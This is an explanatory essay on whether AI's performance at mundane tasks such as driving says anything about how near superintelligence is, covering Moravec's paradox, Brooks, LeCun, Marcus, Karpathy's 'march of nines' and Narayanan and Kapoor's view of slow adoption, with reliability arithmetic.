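# Can AI handle everyday tasks such as driving, and what does the answer say about superintelligence?

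## What counts as a mundane task, and what superintelligence means

Since at least the 1970s, AI researchers have puzzled over why computers do well at work that educated people find hard and badly at things almost anyone can do. The puzzle now matters for forecasts of superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Two events in November 2026 illustrate it clearly. On 11 November California barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering construction zones, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Nine days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude,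 according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities had checked the proof by computer and certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The contrast raises a question of fact and a question of inference. The factual question is how well AI systems now handle driving, cleaning, errands and similar tasks, and across how wide a range of conditions. The question of inference is whether failure at these tasks is evidence that superintelligence is far off, and whether success would be evidence that it is near. People who agree on every crash statistic can still disagree about what the statistics imply. They can also misunderstand each other, because several of the words in this debate have more than one meaning.

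### Mundane tasks

A mundane task is one that most adults do with no more training than ordinary practice. Driving counts, even though it requires lessons and a licence. The definition is based on who can do a task, so it leaves open how hard the task is for a machine. It also doesn't depend on whether the task is physical or mental. Rebooking a cancelled train ticket is mundane, though it can be done without a body. Surgery is physical work that is far from mundane.

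Much of an adult's competence at such tasks lies in being able to do them in places they have never seen. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a paper on what AI research could take from neuroscience, gives the example of cracking an egg, separating the yolk and making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, which it said in April 2026 no existing system could do. It matters that the kitchen is unfamiliar. A robot that makes an omelette on a bench its engineers have laid out has done something impressive, but a visiting relative can make one without being told where anything is kept.

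### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on whether physical tasks count. If they do, an AI that cannot tidy a kitchen is not AGI, whatever else it can do, and it is true by definition that AGI will not arrive before AI can do housework. The same AI might qualify under a definition that excludes physical tasks. An argument that rests only on the label settles very little, because the AI's abilities are the same under both definitions.

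Two papers from early 2026 challenge this definition in different ways. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* argues that a system could be intelligent with no knowledge of the physical world. It adds that a system could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, though a body would make the learning much more tractable. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* objects to using humans as the standard. It argues that people call human intelligence general because they define generality by what humans do, which is circular. On its account, humans adapt well to what evolution demanded of them and poorly to much else, and even the strongest human chess player is weak compared with a modern program. A list of household chores would then test how closely a machine resembles a person. This objection seems right about the word "general", but it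 matters less to anyone asking whether machines can take over human work, since those machines must do human tasks however generality is defined.

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify because it excels in only one domain. In a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom used "intelligence" to cover creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-learning. His list names no physical skills, though it ends in "etc." Yudkowsky sets a stricter standard in *Superintelligent*: in every cognitive domain, the system must either beat all humans by a significant margin or perform as well as anything possibly could. The second condition covers games like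 tic-tac-toe, where nobody can beat perfect play.

Driving is not obviously a cognitive task, since part of it is physical, but a computer can easily turn a wheel by wire. The rest of driving is perception, predicting what other road users will do, and judgement in odd situations, all of which look cognitive in the ordinary sense. An inability to fold laundry is therefore easier to reconcile with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence than an inability to understand a construction zone. The phrase "virtually all" allows exceptions, but the definition doesn't specify how many.

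*Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter, describes several forms that the book says superintelligence could take. A mind might run much faster than a human one, or many smaller intellects might work together as a collective. A system might also have what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, the capacity for intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice, without necessarily being better or faster at the things humans can do. Such a machine could far surpass human scientists but be no better than a teenager at parking a car. This possibility is somewhat at odds with the phrase "virtually all domains", and some disputes over whether such a machine would count as superintelligent depend on which passage one treats as the definition.

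### One-task systems and general-purpose models

The phrase "current AI systems" also covers different kinds of system. Waymo's engineers built its software to drive cars, and it cannot prove a lemma. Claude is a general-purpose model, which means that its developer trained it on broad data and people use it for many tasks, but it does not drive Waymo's taxis. Someone who says that AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot cope with roadworks is therefore describing a whole field of engineering rather than any single system.

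This limits what we can learn about either kind of system from the other. A driverless taxi that performs well is weak evidence that general-purpose models can handle everyday tasks, because a large team may have spent many years on that one task. Its mistakes are equally weak evidence that those models can't. Some robots don't fit neatly into either category, because they run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers often build these models on top of a general-purpose model.

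### Levels of driving automation

Claims that cars can drive themselves need the same care. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and three of these levels come up often in this debate.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed while a human supervises, as in the many new cars that combine lane centring with adaptive cruise control. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set limits. Waymo's taxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are Level 4. A Level 5 car would need no driver on any trip a competent human could manage, which might include an unmarked mountain track in sleet.

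The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 is whether the human or the car has to notice trouble. A Level 2 car may drive for an hour without the human touching the wheel, but it is still Level 2 because the human had to be ready the whole time. You can therefore tell little about a car's level from a video of it driving smoothly.

A Level 4 system's limits are called its operational design domain, meaning the places, roads and conditions in which its makers intend it to work. For example, Waymo had allowed its cars onto freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*. After California's order, the company withdrew from freeways everywhere but kept driving on surface streets. The cars were still Level 4, but their domain was smaller. Whether AI can drive therefore depends on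 which roads and weather the question covers.

### Moravec's paradox

The November contrast fits a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to show "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" at perceiving the world and moving through it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had made a related point about self-knowledge in 1986, writing that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". In 1994, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

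Moravec was writing from experience. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their machines. Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* that the results were a shock, because the reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. According to Moravec (1984), in *Mobile Robots*, a wheeled robot named the Stanford Cart moved a metre at a time and computed for about 15 minutes before each move, so it took about five hours to cross a large room.

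Moravec himself attributed the problem to a lack of computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at the functions for which people are specially wired. *The Universal Robot* refined the estimate to about a billion computations per second to match the human retina and, scaling up from that, ten trillion to match the whole brain. By the same reckoning, average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

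Such a gap closes as hardware improves. Moravec expected it to close within fifty years, with robots that combined human-like perception and reasoning arriving between 2030 and 2040. The popular version of the paradox, that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI and vice versa, omits this time limit. An online post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, also notes that people now use the term differently from the original claim about computation.

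Moravec attributed the gap to evolution. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years because survival depended on them, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Nearly all people and most animals can see and move without conscious effort, so people do not notice how hard these tasks are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, so selection has had little time to improve it. People are not very good at it in absolute terms, but this was not obvious until there were computers to compare them with. If Moravec is right, older skills should be harder to reproduce in a machine.

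The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts this story in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He argues that reasoning may be recent, but it builds on everything animal brains learned earlier, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without that foundation. The programs Moravec had in mind worked only in closed domains with fully specified rules. Moravec partly conceded this at the time, remarking that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

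Narayanan's main objection is about selection. Nobody has tested the paradox by sampling tasks and plotting their difficulty for people against their difficulty for AI, and the result would depend heavily on which tasks went into the sample. The essay's own examples fill all four combinations:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
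| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; picking hit songs |

Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and computers, since programmers solve them every day. They also tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, where almost nobody makes progress. They focus on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as soccer, because people prove that it can be done, and web search, because it is so useful. Anyone who looks only at these tasks will see a strong negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for computers, whether or not one exists across tasks in general.

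The objection seriously weakens the paradox as a law, and therefore as a way to forecast. Object recognition was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning transformed it around 2012. But the objection does not disprove the individual cases. Robots of the 1970s really did struggle with blocks, however researchers came to notice it. A weaker claim also survives, that how hard a task is for people reveals little about how hard it will be for AI. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, describes the correlation as weak at best. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. The selection objection also applies to the pairing of the Riemann hypothesis with a freeway ban, because it is a striking pair among thousands of duller comparisons.

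### Three views

People who accept most of these facts still draw different conclusions about superintelligence. Some think that an AI that cannot reliably do what ordinary adults do must be far from outthinking humanity. Others think that progress on everyday tasks is real, but that moving from a working demonstration to dependable use takes many years, and will for more ambitious kinds of AI too. Still others think that superintelligence could arrive through cognitive work such as mathematics, programming and AI research before any machine can reliably do kitchen work.

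## The view that AI without everyday skills is far from superintelligence

Rodney Brooks made the clearest statement of the sceptical view in May 2019. Brooks is a roboticist who once ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He had followed driverless cars since 1987, when he heard the first announcement of a car driving itself on a German autobahn, and he expected them to succeed eventually. He was arguing against people who expected AGI to arrive before driverless cars.

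### The lower-bound argument

Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, started from a remark by Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project and then ran the driving company Aurora. Urmson had said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly, over the next 30 to 50 years. The argument that Brooks built on this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI with human-level general ability could drive a car at least as well as a person.
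2. Machines that can drive like a person are 30 to 50 years away.
3. Human-level AI is therefore at least 30 to 50 years away.

Brooks called a self-driving car "a lower bound on human level intelligence", meaning that an AI with human-level intelligence should at least be able to drive. He never suggested that a working driverless car would mean AGI had arrived, since a car can drive itself without general intelligence.

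Readers objected in the comments that cities could put beacons on the roads, or that one central system could steer all the cars. Brooks thought both ideas had some merit but didn't affect his argument. He replied that the abilities of a human-level AI are "strictly a superset" of the ability to drive, so human-level AI must take at least as long to achieve as self-driving. Changing the roads lets society manage with less than full self-driving, but it doesn't make full self-driving any easier to achieve. Another reader asked whether an AGI would need to drive at all, since driving might be mostly reflex. Brooks answered that a machine that can't do what people can be taught to do "is not as general as a human, so it is not AGI".

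### Testing the logic

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. If every AGI can drive like a person, the first AGI cannot come before the first machine that can do so. If that machine arrives no earlier than 2049, 30 years after Brooks wrote, then neither does AGI.

The first premise is true by definition if AGI means a machine that can do whatever people can be taught to do. It fails if the term covers only cognitive work, because that definition doesn't require the machine to drive. A sceptic could still defend the premise as a prediction, since it would be odd for a machine to beat people at nearly all cognitive work and yet lack the perception and judgement that driving needs. But a driver has to use both within a second or so, on a moving scene, with no second attempt. A system might give an excellent analysis of a photograph of roadworks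 after a minute's thought and still be useless at driving. Under the cognitive definition, the premise is therefore a plausible guess about which abilities occur together, and the conclusion is no more certain than that guess.

The second premise has a different weakness. Urmson may have been predicting when driverless cars would be widespread, rather than when machines would first be able to drive. One commenter collected interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in lasting 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant Level 5, driving with no driver anywhere. The argument needs the date when a machine first has the ability, so if Urmson's figure was about adoption, it can't be used to set the earliest date for AGI. Adoption also depends on money, regulation and how long people keep their old cars. In *Four Time Scales for Technology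 Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks himself warned that people often jump between the time scales of research, hype and deployment, and so make badly wrong predictions. His 2019 argument comes close to doing this.

Brooks also drew a stronger conclusion than his premises allow. He cited a book by Martin Ford in which 18 AI experts, including Brooks, gave dates for AGI that averaged 2099, and he judged the group "wildly optimistic". But 2099 was 80 years away, well beyond Urmson's range, so the lower bound can't show that it was too early. Brooks's conclusion also depends on driving being "a very low bound", meaning that a machine that can drive would still need much more work to reach human-level ability. He stated this belief in the essay without arguing for it. It matters more to the question of superintelligence than the lower bound itself, because it concerns how much progress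 is still needed after machines can drive.

### What happens once the bound has been met

If AGI requires the ability to drive, it cannot arrive before machines can drive. Once they can, this lower bound rules out only dates that have already passed, and AGI might be two years away or two hundred. Similarly, a student has to finish school before training as a doctor, but after they finish, that requirement no longer helps predict when they will qualify.

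Waymo's taxis seem to meet the bound, but Brooks says they fall short. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), he listed three groups of people who help the cars: customer agents, remote staff who can give a car commands, and gig workers who do things like shutting a door that a passenger left open. He had argued in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that cars needing this kind of remote help fall short of Level 4, and that no company claims Level 5. He has relaxed his scoring enough to count Waymo-style services towards one of his old predictions, but he calls them a "watered down system". The 2019 argument still applies by his standard, though it would need a new date based on new evidence. Someone who accepts that Waymo's taxis can drive, within their limits, should regard the argument as expired.

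A sceptic can reasonably reply that driving was only one example. If AGI must be able to do everything that people can be taught, it can't arrive until AI has mastered all the other skills too. Brooks's January scorecard includes several examples. Children of three or four can find their way around a cluttered house on their first visit, and by four they can open doors with handles they have never seen before. A nine-year-old could do nearly all of a delivery driver's work outside the van if the parcels were lighter. Brooks had seen no robot do anything like it, even in a laboratory. This argument is stronger than the one about driving because a single success can't refute it. But it depends entirely on the broad definition of AGI, and it includes no date for AGI's arrival.

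Some sceptics don't use this argument. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, dismisses fears of runaway AI in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, but he treats self-driving cars as a proven technology that could prevent most of the harm from road accidents. His reasons, which don't depend on how safely AI drives, are that intelligence is not a single measurable quantity, that self-improvement runs into limits as other processes do, and that computers have no goals of their own.

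### Performance and competence

Many people find the sceptical view persuasive simply because AI keeps producing astonishing results and then failing at something trivial. This pattern suggests that the results mean less than they appear to. In an essay on the mistakes people make when predicting AI, Brooks (2017) explained why this might be so.

Brooks wrote that when we watch a person do one thing well, we estimate what else they can do, and we are usually right. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we expect them to know how to pay on the bus. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can presumably also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far it flies, and whether a three-month-old baby could join in. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer any questions. Brooks argued that when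 people hear of a machine's performance, they credit the machine with the competence of a person who performed equally well. For example, a reader who learns that Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may picture a great mathematician, with the ordinary good sense that even an unworldly mathematician has.

The Frisbee example is out of date, since general-purpose models now answer questions like these easily. The essay also said that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and that is out of date too. By January 2026 Brooks was crediting AI coding assistants with "real progress", though in what he called a narrow field. The warning about inference still holds without these examples, because it never depended on which tasks machines failed at.

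Brooks's rule also works against the sceptics. His essay describes a hardware-shop employee who sends a customer to the garden tools when asked for an electrical fitting. The customer sensibly concludes that the employee doesn't know the shop, and asks someone else the next question. Inferring general incompetence from one failure is sound for people because human abilities tend to go together. If machine abilities don't go together in the same way, a machine's failure is as poor a guide to its other abilities as its success. We would think very little of a person who drove into a clearly marked construction zone, but under Brooks's rule we can't conclude from the same mistake that an AI can't do research. This is a problem for the loose argument that something so bad at ordinary life can't be close to outthinking us, but not for the lower-bound argument, because that relies on a definition.

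Brooks relies on neither argument in his latest statement, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, from November 2026. He grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, have had "tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which transformed one industry after another for nearly two centuries but turned out to be wrong for aeroplanes. He writes that current methods may also reach a limit, but that nobody knows when, or how far they can go first. This is more cautious than his 2019 essay, which gave a minimum number of years.

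### LeCun's teenager

Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, bases his case on how people learn. He has often pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Companies developing self-driving cars have had far more driving data to learn from. One of Brooks's commenters estimated in 2019 that Tesla's newer cars alone covered six billion miles a year, equal to about 20,000 years of continuous driving. LeCun reasons that if all this data has not produced a car that can drive anywhere, current AI must lack something that the teenager has.

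LeCun made the argument again in Seoul in October 2026, this time saying that a teenager needs only a few hours to learn to drive. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reported him as saying that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard. He accepts that language models are good at programming and mathematics, but attributes this to the predictable sequences in both subjects and says that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict.

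The usual reply is that the teenager brings years of relevant experience to those twenty hours of lessons. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours, and in that time has watched objects move and fall, ridden in cars, and guessed what other people were about to do. A fair comparison would measure how much driving practice a machine needs after similar preparation.

LeCun agrees with most of this, and his research programme is based on it. He thinks early experience gives the teenager a world model, which lets them predict what will happen next and how their own actions would change it. He thinks machines need one too, and that language models will not acquire it. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. The disagreement is therefore about whether existing methods can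 supply the missing background, and LeCun now has a commercial interest in the answer.

Some early evidence suggests that background learning helps. Choromanska (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, tested world models of a type that LeCun advocates, which learn to predict a compressed description of a scene instead of every pixel. The new model had no training in how to drive. It received a view from a point about 20 metres ahead and chose a path there from 8,192 candidates. Its choices ended 2.8 metres from the goal on average, about three quarters of the width of a traffic lane. When a second system learned to drive by imitation, building on part of the pretrained model raised its score on a driving benchmark from 80.2 to 85.4. This gain is consistent with the reply, but it is modest, and the experiment did not measure whether pretraining reduced the practice needed to anything like a teenager's 20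 hours.

I think a stronger objection is that LeCun's argument is about how fast a system learns, while superintelligence is defined by what a system can do once it has learned.

An AI that learns slowly can still become very good at tasks where examples are plentiful or practice is easy to arrange, and a company that has trained one car can copy the result to all its others. Slow learning matters more where examples are scarce, such as a job in an unfamiliar kitchen or a field of science with little data. How much the argument weakens forecasts of superintelligence depends on how much cognitive work has this scarcity, which LeCun's comparison with the teenager doesn't establish.

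LeCun's view has not changed. At Davos in January 2026, he said that none of the companies building humanoid robots knew how to make them smart enough to be useful, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In November, when Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, as the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported. This answers Musk only if superintelligence includes driving, or if driving is a fair sign of the understanding that superintelligence would need, and LeCun believes the second.

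### Unusual cases

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that standard neural networks generalise well to examples like those in their training but poorly to examples outside it. He later applied the point to driverless cars and language models. On this view, more data improves a system's handling of common situations, but situations that the data did not contain keep arising.

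Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on the road, and a car meets each kind once in ten million miles. Most drivers will never see any particular kind, but an ordinary motorist will meet one kind or another every thousand miles, or about once a month. A car that has learned only the common cases will keep meeting events from this "long tail" that it hasn't learned to handle.

People cope with the long tail by working out what is going on. One of Brooks's commenters imagined a 16-year-old on a first solo drive who brakes when a football rolls into the road, because a child may run after it. In winter, the same driver sees a snowball of the same size roll off a lawn where children are building snowmen and drives over it, without having to be taught the two cases separately.

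In his January scorecard, Brooks described a real case from outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A lorry was parked facing up a steep, narrow street, and a delivery driver was moving a nine-foot load onto its tail lift. The load stuck out beyond the lorry's side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed away, and it tried twice more. He wrote that any human driver would have realised that the lorry was going to leave uphill, and would have turned round. The Waymo eventually did turn round, and Brooks inferred that a remote worker had told it to.

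One reply is that a car doesn't need to master the long tail of rare events to be worth having. Most crashes come from a small number of common mistakes, as another of Brooks's commenters pointed out, so a car that avoids those could be safer than a person even if strange events always confuse it. Brooks told a different enthusiast that average performance does not include performance in edge cases, and that edge cases were delaying deployment. Both can be right, because a car can be safe on average while understanding very little, but the argument about superintelligence depends on how much the car understands.

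The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with the claim that neural networks always fail outside their training data, since nobody had found the proof before and it could not have been in that data. Marcus's argument needs to be narrower. A mathematician can discard a thousand failed attempts and have a computer check the one that works, whereas a car on a steep street gets a single attempt that nothing checks beforehand. Unusual cases may therefore be a major obstacle wherever mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to detect in advance, and a much smaller one where a system can try again.

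## The view that progress is real but reliability comes slowly

Some researchers accept that AI will learn to drive, clean and run errands, but expect years of work between the first convincing demonstration of each skill and a service that people can depend on. They expect the same of most other uses of AI. Andrej Karpathy came to this view while leading Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor came to it largely through the history of earlier technologies, such as electricity.

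### The march of nines

Around 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car. It drove perfectly, and he thought self-driving was very close. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving was still nowhere near done. He meant that it was not yet so widespread that people no longer need a licence, a much higher standard than a taxi service in some cities.

Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. He claims each extra nine takes as much work as the one before, and that a demonstration needs only the first. By his rough estimate, his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

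A good test ride reveals little about a car's reliability. Patel put the human rate at about one mistake every 400,000 miles. A car that made one every 1,000 miles would still complete a 20-mile demonstration without a mistake 98% of the time, so a passenger could hardly tell it from a car that matched the human rate. But it would make mistakes 400 times as often as a human, a gap of 2.6 nines. At one nine every two years, roughly Tesla's pace, closing that gap would take about five more years.

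Karpathy thinks serious software has the same problem, because one mistake can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel added that an AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, writes code very quickly. If it made one catastrophic mistake for every seven years' worth of code a person would write, those mistakes would happen far more often than every seven years.

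Patel also doubted that other kinds of AI would take as long as driving. He suggested that much of the delay came from having to develop basic perception and common sense, which general-purpose models now supply. Moving AI into a new job might then be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy replied that these models still have many gaps and that he didn't know how much they really supply without further work. If Patel is right, new applications start from a better position, but a system that starts with two nines of reliability still needs four more if its job requires six.

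### Errors in long tasks

Many tasks consist of a series of steps that must all go right. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A task of 100 steps therefore succeeds about 37% of the time when p = 0.99 and about 90% of the time when p = 0.999.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
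| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine of reliability lets a system handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. If systems gained a nine every two years, the length of task they could manage would double about every seven months. Progress can therefore seem very slow to someone waiting for a safe car, even while the length of tasks that AI can finish is growing very fast.

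But the formula is only a rough guide. TinyFish's *the exponent borrows two things nobody has measured* points out that the formula needs a single success rate per step, which the evidence doesn't provide. Real steps aren't independent either. An agent that misreads its instructions may get everything afterwards wrong, while another run of the same task goes perfectly. If errors cluster in a few bad runs, more runs finish without an error than pⁿ predicts from the average error rate.

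### When a system can correct its errors

The formula also assumes that one wrong step ruins the task. People often make mistakes in long tasks and still finish, because they notice and fix most of them. If a system fixes a fraction c of its errors, the chance that a step leaves an unfixed error falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent that is right on 99% of steps and fixes nine errors in ten does as well as one that is right on 99.9% of steps, so it finishes a 100-step task about 90% of the time instead of 37%. If it fixes only half its errors, it finishes about 61% of the time.

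Agents do seem to recover from many of their errors. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92, using 2.6 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. Even one fatal error per million tokens would have meant about 2,600 fatal errors. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan criticised Google for withholding the code and for a "single prompt" that ran to many thousands of lines. But they accepted that agents can now work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

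An agent can only fix an error that it notices. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general assistant tasks, such as looking things up on the web and handling files, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On the assistant tasks, however, they were little better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed.

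The researchers also ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced faults into the agents' tools. Agents coped well with the faults but often did worse when the instructions were reworded. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of his July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) reports that accuracy rose sharply across 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

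Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, so this result doesn't show that agents have stopped gaining nines. On their measure of consistent outcomes, an agent that fails a task five times out of five scores as highly as one that succeeds five times out of five. Karpathy's nines measure how often an agent succeeds, so an agent can gain nines while its consistency score hardly moves. The study is better evidence about whether users can predict when an agent will fail, which matters a great deal to anyone thinking of leaving it unsupervised.

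### The long tail

Rare situations are the main reason the later nines take so long. As engineers fix the common failures, the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles gives its makers 100 failures to study in 100,000 miles. If it fails once every 100,000 miles, they need 10 million miles to collect as many. It also becomes harder to prove that the car has improved. To show with 95% confidence that a car makes fewer than one mistake per 400,000 miles, a company needs about 1.2 million miles without any mistakes, and it may have to restart the count after a major software change.

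Karpathy's claim that each nine of reliability takes equal work therefore can't refer to miles driven, since each nine takes about ten times as many miles as the last. The work stays constant only if the company's fleet, simulators or methods improve enough to offset the extra miles. His claim is a practitioner's impression from five years when Tesla's fleet was growing quickly, and it might not hold for a technology that produces less data.

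A company also can't release 100,000 unfinished cars to find the rare events sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop, in which a better system produced better data, which improved the system further. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but driverless cars have needed more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the one before.

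### Capability, the cost of errors, and adoption

"Delay" can refer to three problems. A system may be unable to do the task well. It may do the task well, but not well enough for a job where mistakes have serious consequences. Or it may be good enough, but customers, companies and regulators are slow to adopt it.

A car that couldn't interpret a construction zone would have a capability problem even if crashes did no harm. A car that made one mistake every 1,000 miles would be ready for sale if crashes did no harm, so the harm from its mistakes keeps it off the market. A car that already drove more safely than people could still be rare because it was expensive or because the law didn't allow it. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo had very few cars mainly because they weren't economical, and he expected law, insurance and public attitudes to matter for other kinds of AI too. His example was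 people putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans", which is purely a problem of adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory centres on adoption. Their category of "normal" technology includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the long process by which people and organisations change how they work. Electricity's productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories gained little until their owners had redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons.

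This argument is about AI's effects on society, and it has much less bearing on when very capable systems will exist. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay allows that sudden improvements in AI methods "are certainly possible". It gives separate reasons for rejecting superintelligence and describes the concept, as people usually understand it, as incoherent. It argues that human performance is already near the limit of what is possible in many areas, such as forecasting, and that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. But neither reason depends on how long driverless cars took. Someone could accept the whole account of slow adoption and still expect a laboratory to build a superintelligence in 2028.

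The 2025 essay presented the argument about slow impacts as sound even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, but in his July 2026 keynote Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems improving themselves. Even that, he said, wouldn't suddenly put everyone out of work, because medicines would still need trials and organisations would still need to change. A critic had already objected in *ai is not normal technology* that impacts may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI a continuation of earlier technologies. The objection is fair because electricity couldn't help with the research needed to improve it, so we can't infer from its history what happens when a technology can help improve itself.

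Slow adoption also gives little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

Narayanan thinks an AI agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and working without human review. Waymo's taxis do high-stakes work with nobody at the wheel, but they can only drive. A coding assistant is general-purpose and may work on important software, but a programmer reviews the result. This limit weakens with each new nine of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

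### Where checking is cheap

The most serious objection to this view is that mistakes in driving are unusually serious. A crash can't be undone, whereas much cognitive work is more like searching for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

If a system succeeds with probability q on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. The agent that finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Even a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding within 3,000. If a checker can also reliably recognise success, a developer can increase reliability by using more computing power, without waiting years for the system's failure rate to fall tenfold.

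Narayanan points out that a score of 70% might describe an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, or one that has a 30% chance of failing at any task. He calls the second kind pretty useless for deployment, since nobody can tell when it will fail. But if its work is easy to check reliably, the second agent becomes the better one. It will solve about 97% of the tasks within three attempts, while the consistent agent stays at 70% however often it tries.

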